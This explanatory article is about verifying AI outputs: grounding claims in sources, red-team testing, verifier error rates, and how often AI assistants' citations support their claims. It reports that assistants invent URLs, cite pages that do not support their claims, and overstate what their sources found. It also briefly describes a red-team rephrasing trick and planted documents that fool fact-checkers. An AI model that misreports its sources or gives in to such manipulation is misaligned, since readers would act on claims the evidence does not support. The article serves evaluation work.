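# Verifying AI systems before deployment: external grounding, red-team evaluation and uncertainty reporting

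## What it means to verify an AI output

Verifying an AI output means checking whether a particular answer or claim is correct, using a procedure that could show it to be wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, write equally fluent sentences whether the content is true or false, so a reader can rarely tell which it is from the wording and usually needs other evidence.

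People who build, test and buy AI systems have three main ways to verify them. External grounding checks whether something outside the model, such as a document, a database, a test run or a formal proof, supports an output. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, to find out whether they can and how easily. Uncertainty reporting gives a figure for how often similar answers turn out to be right, or for how far the true failure rate might be from the rate measured in a test.

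Suppose a man on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a medical AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. The assistant replies that the combination raises his risk of bleeding, and cites a clinical guideline. Grounding the answer means checking what the guideline says about the two drugs. A red-teamer would rephrase the question until the warning disappears, perhaps by claiming that a doctor has already approved the combination. An uncertainty report would tell the clinic that runs the assistant how often its answers about drug interactions are right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists false medical information among the failures that AI developers already need to prevent.

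### Verification, validation and evaluation

Engineers applied the terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation to whole products long before language models existed. The *Outline* (2025), a plan for an AI testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers all four, which are usually grouped as "TEVV".

Evaluation means determining, by a clear and documented method, whether or how far something meets defined criteria. Verification and validation are both types of evaluation. NIST, using wording from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, describes verification as ensuring that what the developers produced meets the requirements they started from. Validation ensures that the product meets the requirements of its intended use, which requires knowing who will use it and for what. Testing is one of many ways to evaluate. It measures something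 through a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, such as counting how many inputs from a dataset get the expected response.

*Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats an engineering shorthand in which verification means answering "Are we building the system right?" and validation means answering "Are we building the right system?" The medical assistant could pass verification and fail validation. If its specification requires a guideline citation in every answer, and every answer has one, it passes verification. But if patients routinely forget to mention their other medicines, and the assistant never asks, it is still the wrong system for patients. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which deals with military and other safety-critical uses, makes the same distinction and includes the absence of unacceptable risk in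 the operating environment as part of validation.

The only requirement for a single output, such as an answer or a claim, is that it be correct, so verifying it in this narrow sense means checking whether it is correct. "Evaluation" also has a narrower sense in daily AI work, where it usually means running a system on a set of tests and reporting how it performed.

The vocabulary is not settled. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed its standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as a draft outline. A week later, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) asked for public comments, due October 6, on how to define the same four terms. NIST gives "red teaming" as an example of a term that AI developers use inconsistently with one another and with other fields. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that red teaming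 has to fit inside TEVV, and that TEVV for AI has to fit inside TEVV for software generally.

### One answer and a whole system

A reviewer can finish checking the warfarin answer but not the assistant, because patients can phrase questions in endless ways and the next question may be unlike any in the test.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that engineers can model conventional software as a set of states with rules for moving between them, then prove properties of it or at least test every line and branch. They have no comparable standard of complete coverage for AI systems, so they rely on testing that gives them much lower confidence. NIST also says that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. It warns readers to expect evaluation results to be probabilities that become outdated as the systems and their surroundings change. *Paradigms of AI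 Evaluation* (2025) found that the test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) approach is one of the least represented in recent AI research, although it provides strong assurances. TEVV requires an understanding of the system's workings that is often missing for general-purpose models.

How testers approach a system also affects what they find. In a pilot study, NIST (2025) examined several applications at three levels: fixed lists of prompts, red teaming by people trying to break the application's rules, and field testing by people using it more or less normally. Scores ran up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. For validity and reliability, a meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A travel planner scored 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36. The fixed prompts gave the meal planner its highest risk score but the travel planner its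 lowest, so anyone who saw only the travel planner's fixed-prompt score would have underestimated the risk found at the other two levels. The pilot was small (the meal planner's fixed list had eight prompts), and NIST cautions against comparing scores between applications.

Checking a single answer protects the patient who is about to act on it, while checking the whole system helps whoever decides whether patients should have access to it.

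### Verifiers, oracles and two kinds of mistake

The verifier is whatever checks the output. For the medical assistant, it might be a pharmacist, a script that confirms the cited page exists, or a second language model. Verifiers vary greatly in price and reliability.

The strongest verifier is an oracle, a check whose result everyone agrees to treat as the truth. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) assumes an oracle that labels any answer right or wrong and costs more than every other verifier. Using it on every answer in a continuous stream is prohibitively expensive, so a cheaper, less reliable "weak verifier" decides most cases and sends the uncertain ones to the oracle. For the medical assistant, the oracle might be a panel of specialists who search the literature afresh for each question. A clinic couldn't pay for a thousand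 such reviews a day, but it could pay for two hundred once to measure how accurate its weak verifier is.

An oracle depends on people agreeing to treat it as one, though. When NIST's annotators judged whether applications had broken their own rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 964 uncalibrated annotations.

The model judge, a language model that scores a model's outputs, is a cheap verifier that has become very common. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes automated evaluations, often with a language model as the grader, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. Model judges are attractive because they work at scale and score consistently. Consistency also has a drawback, since a judge with an error about warfarin will apply it to every answer about the drug.

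A verifier can make two mistakes. A false accept lets a wrong output through, and a false reject turns a correct one away. Hajihashemi and Shen's definitions of the two rates have different denominators:

- false-accept rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- false-reject rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) likewise recommends that measures of accuracy account for both kinds of error, which it calls false positives and false negatives. Researchers who study verifiers often use "positive" to mean that an answer is correct, but someone who thinks of the verifier as an alarm uses it to mean that the answer is wrong. The terms "accept" and "reject" avoid this ambiguity.

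The verifier's two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If it wrongly accepts an answer that ibuprofen is fine, the man may bleed, whereas if it wrongly rejects the warning, he only has to wait for a pharmacist.

### What the base rate does to a good verifier

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, a base error rate of 10 percent. The verifier rejects 80 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones, so its false-accept rate is 20 percent and its false-reject rate is 5 percent. Now suppose the same verifier checks a set of answers of which half are wrong.

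| | 100 of 1,000 wrong | 500 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 475 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.3% (20 of 875) | 17.4% (100 of 575) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 | 400 |
| Right answers rejected | 45 | 25 |
| Share of rejected answers that were right | 36% (45 of 125) | 5.9% (25 of 425) |

Nothing about the verifier has changed, yet "accepted" means something quite different in the two columns. A patient who reads an accepted answer faces a 1 in 44 chance of error in one case and more than 1 in 6 in the other. In general, if $w$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $a$ the false-accept rate and $r$ the false-reject rate, then

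$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)(1-r)}.$$

When this verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is wrong fall by a factor of 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20), whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 42.75, and even odds become 1 to 4.75. A buyer who hears only that the verifier "catches 80 percent of errors" does not yet know how many errors will remain, because that also depends on how many there were to begin with.

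When errors are rare, the opposite problem arises, and most of the answers the verifier rejects are correct. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the verifier rejects 80 wrong answers and 495 right ones. A pharmacist who reviews the rejected answers would find nothing wrong with about six in seven.

The verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of how much it helps. Accuracy is 93.5 percent in the first column and 87.5 percent in the second, although the verifier raises the share of right answers far more in the second. A verifier that accepted every answer would be 90 percent accurate in the first column without improving the results. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) propose a better measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.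 The gain is 97.7 − 90 = 7.7 percentage points in the first column and 82.6 − 50 = 32.6 in the second. It estimates how much the share of right answers would rise if the system kept producing new answers until the verifier accepted one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairings of answering model and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts, and the predicted gains matched the observed ones more closely at ten attempts than at three.

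The table keeps the two error rates fixed while the answers change, but in practice the rates seldom stay fixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, had three models check one another's solutions, and errors by the weakest model were easier for all three to spot than errors by the stronger two. A better assistant may therefore make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to catch. If an upgrade halves the wrong answers from 100 to 50 but doubles the false-accept rate to 40 percent, 20 wrong answers get through, the same number as before. A clinic that changes the model behind its assistant needs to measure its verifier's error rates again.

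### Why a model is a weak check on itself

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the model that wrote it to review it. This can catch slips, such as a dropped "not" or an arithmetic error, that the model would avoid on a second try. It helps much less when the model has learned something false, because the review draws on the same training and is likely to repeat the mistake.

How much a second verifier helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The verifier in the first column let 20 wrong answers through. A second verifier with the same error rates and independent mistakes would catch 80 percent of those 20, leaving 4. If it instead made exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 20 would remain, even though its error rates would be the same in both cases.

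Researchers have found direct evidence that models share mistakes in this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it agrees with that answer. Judges therefore overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that the gains from verification were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the verifier came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

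Shared bias may be only part of the reason self-review is weak. Lu and colleagues also suspect that newer reasoning models already check their work while answering, which would leave little for a further review to find. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training can make even small models much better judges of their own solutions. But such training does not make the review independent, and a clinic would still need outside labels to learn which errors the review misses.

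Adding more judges helps less than the head count suggests. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard approximation for the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine model judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1 percent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten other judges, which makes that panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At a given correlation $\rho$, adding judges cannot raise the equivalent number above $1/\rho$, so at 0.391 even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer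 than 2.6 independent ones.

Companies face a similar problem when they test their own products. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust developers who are "checking their own homework", and propose independent auditors with access to confidential information. Developers are inclined to miss their own mistakes because of commercial interest, whereas a model checking an output is inclined to miss mistakes because it shares training with the model that wrote it.

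The obvious independent check on the medical assistant's answer is the guideline it cites, because the committee that wrote the guideline never saw the answer and had no stake in it. But someone still has to compare the two, and if the clinic gives that job to the model that wrote the answer, the check loses some of its independence.

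## Checking claims against outside sources

A long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong, so a single verdict on it is of little use to a clinic or a patient. The usual remedy is decompose-then-verify. A program splits the answer into atomic claims, which a checker can judge true or false one at a time, and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It then searches for evidence, labels each claim supported or unsupported, and combines the labels into a score. Language models usually do the splitting and labelling.

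In 2023, Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore, which measures the fraction of a text's atomic claims that a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, supports. Two methods followed this approach in 2024. SAFE, by Wei, Yang and colleagues, checks claims against web search results, and VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer, excludes opinions and other statements that can't be verified.

Suppose the medical assistant gives the man on warfarin this answer:

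> Ibuprofen raises your risk of bleeding while you take warfarin. It can irritate the stomach lining, and it makes platelets less sticky. Paracetamol is less likely to irritate the stomach, but too much can damage the liver, and regular use can increase warfarin's effect. In a 2019 audit in Leeds, one in nine warfarin patients had taken ibuprofen in the past month.

The advice on paracetamol is wrong, because full doses over many days can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. A pipeline might turn the answer into six claims:

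| Claim after splitting and rewriting | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. | Guideline, section on painkillers | Supported |
| Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining. | Same section | Supported |
| Ibuprofen makes platelets less sticky. | Same section | Supported |
| Paracetamol is safe for people who take warfarin. | Guideline's recommendation of paracetamol | Supported |
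| Paracetamol does not irritate the stomach. | Drug reference | Supported |
| In a 2019 audit in Leeds, one in nine warfarin patients had taken ibuprofen in the past month. | None | Unsupported |

The score is the answer's factual precision:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%.$$

The verifier's acceptance of "Paracetamol is safe for people who take warfarin" is labelled correct, but the original claim was false. The splitter dropped "at any dose", so the verifier did not check the part that was wrong. If the splitter had kept those words, the claim would have failed and precision would have been 4/6, or 67 percent.

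Precision also rewards short answers. If the assistant had replied only that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, it would have scored 100 percent without mentioning warfarin. A measure of completeness, usually called recall, corrects for this:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{needed facts that the answer states correctly}}{\text{all needed facts}}.$$

A pharmacist might decide that the man needs four facts: the bleeding risk, a safer painkiller, its maximum dose, and the symptoms for which he should see a doctor. The answer includes the first two, so its recall is 50 percent. Recall is harder to automate than precision because someone has to list the needed facts, and two pharmacists may write different lists.

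### Splitting without changing the meaning

Splitters can cut too finely or not finely enough. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several on biographies, general-knowledge answers and long chatbot responses. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.92 claims per text, and a system called DyDecomp produced 1.66. Verification was least accurate after these two, with macro-F1 scores of 65.51 and 65.91. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, so a verifier that accepts everything cannot score above 50.)

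Magomere and colleagues then trained a small model to split texts into claims. They rewarded it when the verifier reached the right verdict, and when a model judge rated each claim as checkable and found that it kept its necessary qualifiers. The trained model produced 8.14 claims per text and raised macro-F1 to 71.75. A model of the same size, given VeriScore's instructions but no extra training, produced 8.33 claims per text and scored 69.76, so better instructions alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over FActScore.

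Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give examples of what FActScore-style splitting loses. The splitting removed "1,000" from a claim about "1,000 years", and it turned a report of what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed. Their system, CREDENCE, uses rules to check that every name, date and number survives, that each claim makes only one assertion, and that no two claims repeat each other. It then repairs the splits that fail. Those rules would still miss the loss of "at any dose", which is neither a name nor a number.

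Rewriting a claim to stand alone causes other problems. Nobody can check "It can irritate the stomach lining" until the program replaces "it" with "ibuprofen", but replacing pronouns may not be enough. Tran and colleagues describe a database that crashed at 09:18 and took a website offline. Once this is split into separate claims, the one about the website no longer includes the time. In *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that a claim can make sense alone but leave open which population, period or measure it refers to. "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" leaves open whether one tablet is enough to raise the risk, which is what the man wants to know.

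A partial remedy is to compare the evidence with the original claim again before settling the verdict. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) split claims into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and judged each slot separately. This cut one model's accuracy from 88.7 to 61.1 percent on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset of short factual claims. A second check against the full claim raised it to 78.7 percent. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting had lowered accuracy, the second check recovered about half of the loss. In the warfarin example, the verifier would see "at any dose" again during the second check.

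### Finding evidence and judging it

Searching separately for every claim is slow and repetitive. SAFE can need 13 calls to models and search engines for a single claim: two to prepare it, five to write queries, five searches and a verdict. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to manage the whole check. EAVer groups claims about the same subject, so the three ibuprofen claims could share one search. It also keeps short notes on what it finds and reuses them to check later claims. It averaged 3.14 searches per answer, compared with 35.88 for FActScore and 106.90 for SAFE.

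Part of that saving comes from skipping the search when EAVer is confident about every claim in a group, so those claims get no external grounding. On one test dataset, EAVer was right about 85.1 percent of its high-confidence claims, 67.3 percent of its medium-confidence ones and 80.4 percent of its low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches. A search about Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread.

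The accuracy test compared EAVer with the three earlier methods, which used GPT-4.1, and with Claude Opus 4.8 without search. In this test, a false accept is an unsupported claim that the verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore (22,532 claims) | False-accept rate | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench (6,954 claims) | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 64.83 | 56.57% | 64.58 | 47.39% |
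| SAFE | 63.40 | 64.01% | 62.10 | 65.60% |
| VeriScore | 63.38 | 55.47% | 60.89 | 50.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 65.11 | 68.79% | 72.21 | 42.11% |
| EAVer | 73.43 | 41.57% | 74.05 | 35.87% |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported in FaStFact-Bench. The share that goes undetected is probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues scored labels only for claims that the splitter had extracted in roughly the annotators' wording. A false statement that the splitter skips still reaches the reader but does not count as a false accept.

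Opus 4.8 beat all three older pipelines on FaStFact-Bench without using outside sources. A strong model can evidently catch many errors using only what it learned in training, though it is still likely to miss any errors it learned there.

Checking claims against outside sources is hard for people too. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) compared experienced fact-checkers with an AI judge that can search the web, using about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. A fifth of the claims were unsupported. The fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be, such as how much evidence justifies the words "most states". Senior experts settled the disputes, and the AI judge's macro-F1 against their rulings was 69.

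The judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60 percent were either correct or ambiguous. The experts' labels were therefore sometimes wrong or debatable, which makes them an imperfect standard for counting the judge's errors.

The Leeds audit is labelled "unsupported" because the search found no support for it. The assistant may have invented the audit, or the clinic may never have put it online. FActScore would count the claim against the answer in either case. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it and to mark everything else true, so the same answer would score six out of six under their rule. A buyer therefore has to know how each factuality score treats claims with no evidence before comparing two of them. Dey and Collomosse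 avoid this problem by including a third label, "not enough information".

A verifier can also reach the right verdict while citing the wrong passage. Dey and Collomosse measured how often the passage cited for a "supported" verdict was enough to establish the claim, using an automatic check they had validated against human evidence labels. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right verdict 67.4 percent of the time, but only 29.7 percent of its "supported" verdicts cited a sufficient passage. Some of the insufficient passages were only about the same topic as the claim. Others supported the claim only when read without the surrounding text. For example, a guideline may recommend a drug and list the exceptions on the next page. The citations in a deployed assistant's answers can fail in the same ways.

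### Combining the labels

Factual precision gives every claim equal weight. If the pipeline had caught the paracetamol error, the answer would have lost one-sixth of its score, the same as for the unconfirmed audit, although only the paracetamol advice could put the man in hospital.

A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any claim in it fails, which produces much higher failure rates for the same system. Wilde and colleagues ran four models on 3,135 prompts. Their judge marked an average of 4.30 percent of the claims in each Claude Opus 4.7 response as false, but 41.1 percent of the model's responses contained at least one false claim. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.85 and 8.9 percent. Claude's responses averaged 17 claims and GPT-5.5's averaged 14, so Claude's had more chances to fail under this rule.

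The strict rule also compounds the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, and those errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 58 percent of correct answers with 17 claims. Because the NewsBench judge leans towards rejection, its counts of flawed responses may be too high unless someone corrects them for its known error rates.

### When splitting helps

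Fact-checkers also split sentences that make several assertions, and the measured benefit varies greatly. Tran and colleagues tested the same verifier, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, on five datasets. It judged each claim whole, after splitting by CREDENCE, and after FActScore-style splitting. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Whole claim | CREDENCE split | FActScore-style split |
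|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.80 | 89.98 | 80.90 |
| PubHealth | 68.80 | 69.91 | 68.59 |
| CovidFact | 69.06 | 71.20 | 49.35 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.13 | 67.00 | 58.30 |
| SciFact | 54.14 | 79.90 | 75.44 |

CREDENCE's gains range from 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims already make a single assertion, to 25.8 points on SciFact, where claims often combine several. In one SciFact example, two parts of a claim about a gene variant are true, but the third is wrong about the effect on nerve cells. The verifier accepted the whole claim but rejected the third part when it judged that part separately.

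The largest gain warrants caution. The table of results gives no sample sizes, but elsewhere Tran and colleagues count 64 supported and 124 refuted claims in SciFact. Answering "refuted" every time would therefore score about 66 percent, well above the 54 percent that the verifier scored on whole claims. They also describe two rules for combining the verdicts on the parts, a majority vote and a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. In the gene example, a majority vote would still have accepted the claim by two to one. The stricter rule produces more "refuted" verdicts, which raises accuracy on a dataset where two-thirds of the claims are refuted, even if splitting makes nothing clearer. The tests also left out claims without a clear verdict, about a third of FEVER and 44 percent of PubHealth, so they don't show whether splitting helps in cases like the Leeds audit.

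In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied when splitting claims into sub-claims works. They split 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model then judged the original rumours.

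The model's macro-F1 was 56.4 when it was given whole rumours with all the evidence. Splitting each rumour into sub-claims and repeating all the evidence after each one gave 58.7, a difference small enough to be chance. Giving each sub-claim only its own evidence gave 62.7, which is 6.25 points above the whole-rumour score. Both split versions included the annotators' correct label for every sub-claim, which no working system would have. Without those labels, giving each sub-claim its own evidence scored 54.9, below the score for whole rumours.

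Akhter and colleagues also tested sub-claim labels predicted by a model. With matched evidence the score was 59.6, though it varied by several points between runs, and with repeated evidence it fell to 43.4. Two other datasets had neither matched evidence nor sub-claim labels. There, splitting claims made no significant difference to the score on 163 claims about COVID-19 and lowered it by 6.7 points on 1,181 claims from a general fact-checking collection.

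So pasting the whole guideline beside each of the six claims in the warfarin answer could do more harm than good. Each claim needs the sentence that bears on it. EAVer does share evidence from its searches, but only among claims about the same subject, and it condenses the evidence first. When Zheng and colleagues switched off the grouping, macro-F1 on FaStFact-Bench fell from 74.05 to 71.82.

### When the source is wrong

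Even if every step works, a "supported" label shows only that a claim matches its source. If the source contains an error, the check will pass answers that repeat it and fail answers that correct it. Kekatos and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers have the same limitation, since they test claims against a web of accepted sources and seldom against the world directly.

Sources also go out of date. Wilde and colleagues give their judge the date of each answer so that it does not penalise the answer because of later news. For a similar reason, Akhter and colleagues used only articles published within two days of each event. Both choices fairly test what someone could have known at the time. But someone asking about a headache needs to know what is true today, and an answer that perfectly matches a guideline may be bad advice if the guideline has since been revised.

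Someone may also plant false evidence. Kekatos and colleagues cite research in which planted documents manipulated fact-verification systems. Anyone can publish a web page falsely claiming that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and a search may return it. Finding the same claim on five pages adds little support if four were copied from the fifth. A clinic can restrict the search to its own library of guidelines, but it will then miss newer research and find evidence for fewer claims.

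Rating a model's sources helps only a little in checking its claims. NewsBench scores cited sources by type, such as scholarly or commercial, and lowers the score of state-controlled media. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source score of the four models, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9 percent of its responses contained no claims that the judge marked false. GPT-5.5 had an average source score of 74.3, and 91.1 percent of its responses contained no such claims.

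When a source changes, someone has to find and revise the verdicts that relied on it. Fact-checking organisations do this by hand. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that applies formal rules for revising beliefs to a collection of published fact-checks. A clinic that records which version of which document supported each claim will at least know what to recheck when a new guideline comes out.

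## How often cited answers are supported by their sources

Many AI assistants now search the web and attach citations to their claims, giving readers sources that a checker would otherwise have to find. For example, a man taking warfarin can click the link beside a sentence about painkillers and bleeding and read the guideline himself. The link helps him only if the page exists, is about warfarin and painkillers, and supports the sentence.

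### Dead links and invented addresses

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested the web addresses cited by eight models with a search tool and two research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. When a page failed to load, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and classed the address as invented if there was none. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the addresses failed to load, and 3 to 13 percent also had no archived copy.

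The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" addresses may have been real pages that it never saved. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but counting those pages as invented would raise the rates.

The causes of dead links also differ between systems. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. For OpenAI's research agent, 65 percent of the dead links had once worked.

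Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker and let them replace bad links before answering. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures count only confirmed dead links, and the tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access. When the team opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11 percent were dead, so the true rates are probably one or two percentage points higher.

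The link checker tests whether a server returns a page but doesn't compare the page with the claim. If the assistant's link to the Leeds audit is dead, the model can replace it with a link to a working page about blood thinners and leave the sentence about one in nine patients unchanged. That could leave the reader worse off, because a dead link would at least have shown that something was wrong.

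### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested all three properties for 14 models on 130 research queries. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the linked page. One model judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and another decided whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the second check if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

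| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For all eleven proprietary models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

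The way search tools choose pages helps explain the gap. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of them rank pages by similarity of meaning. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns pages that mention both, including pages reporting no effect.

Searching more did not increase the percentage of claims that the cited page supported. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make, and the table shows the percentages.

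| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

Links stayed live and relevant throughout. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because a model that has searched more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The results also don't include the number of citations at each depth. A report written after two tool calls probably has few citations, so the high starting figures may be the least certain.

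### How far to trust the judge

All of these support figures depend on a model judge that Onweller and colleagues do not name. They calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it. They cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance check, but don't say whether they did the same for the support check. If they also cut pages for that check, the judge would have rejected every claim whose evidence came later in the page.

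When a passage ended with a citation, their program also applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it. If a paragraph has four sentences and only the last came from the cited page, the other three would probably count as unsupported.

The same group later tested eight model judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, using labels that a person had reviewed (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*). On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones.) The differences were too small to rank the judges, although some were noticeably stricter than others. To make the test difficult, the team had planted errors in about 60 percent of the claims, and only 18.4 percent of the citations supported their claims.

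Suppose the cited pages support 60 percent of a model's claims, and the judge wrongly rejects 20 percent of the supported claims and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the unsupported ones. The measured support rate would be 52 percent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). A lenient judge could overstate support by as much. The large gap between support and relevance is therefore more believable than any single support figure.

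### Results on newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since that study, and the closest tests of those models measure slightly different things. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured whether a report's conclusions are stronger than its cited sources justify. For each conclusion, one program looked for supporting evidence in the cited documents and another looked for limits and counter-evidence. A model judge then scored the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5.

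On one set of research questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high. A human annotator checked 73 conclusions and, of those the judge had scored 3 or more, gave only 62 percent a score that high.

GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent. For the rest, the models relied on what the search tool returned, which can leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their wording to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone was much less effective.

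Ordinary chats show a similar gap between claims and citations. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 prompts through the companies' APIs. Only 1 to 2 percent of the cited URLs were invented. The citation right after a claim supported it 30 to 46 percent of the time. Many of the remaining claims were supported by another cited page or by a search result that the assistant never cited. At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any page the search had returned, and a model judge rated these as the least factual.

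### Where a research agent goes wrong

A citation may fail to support a claim because the model invented the claim, or because it found good evidence and then lost track of the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart in research agents built from several components. Typically, a searcher extracts text from web pages, a researcher turns the extracts into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

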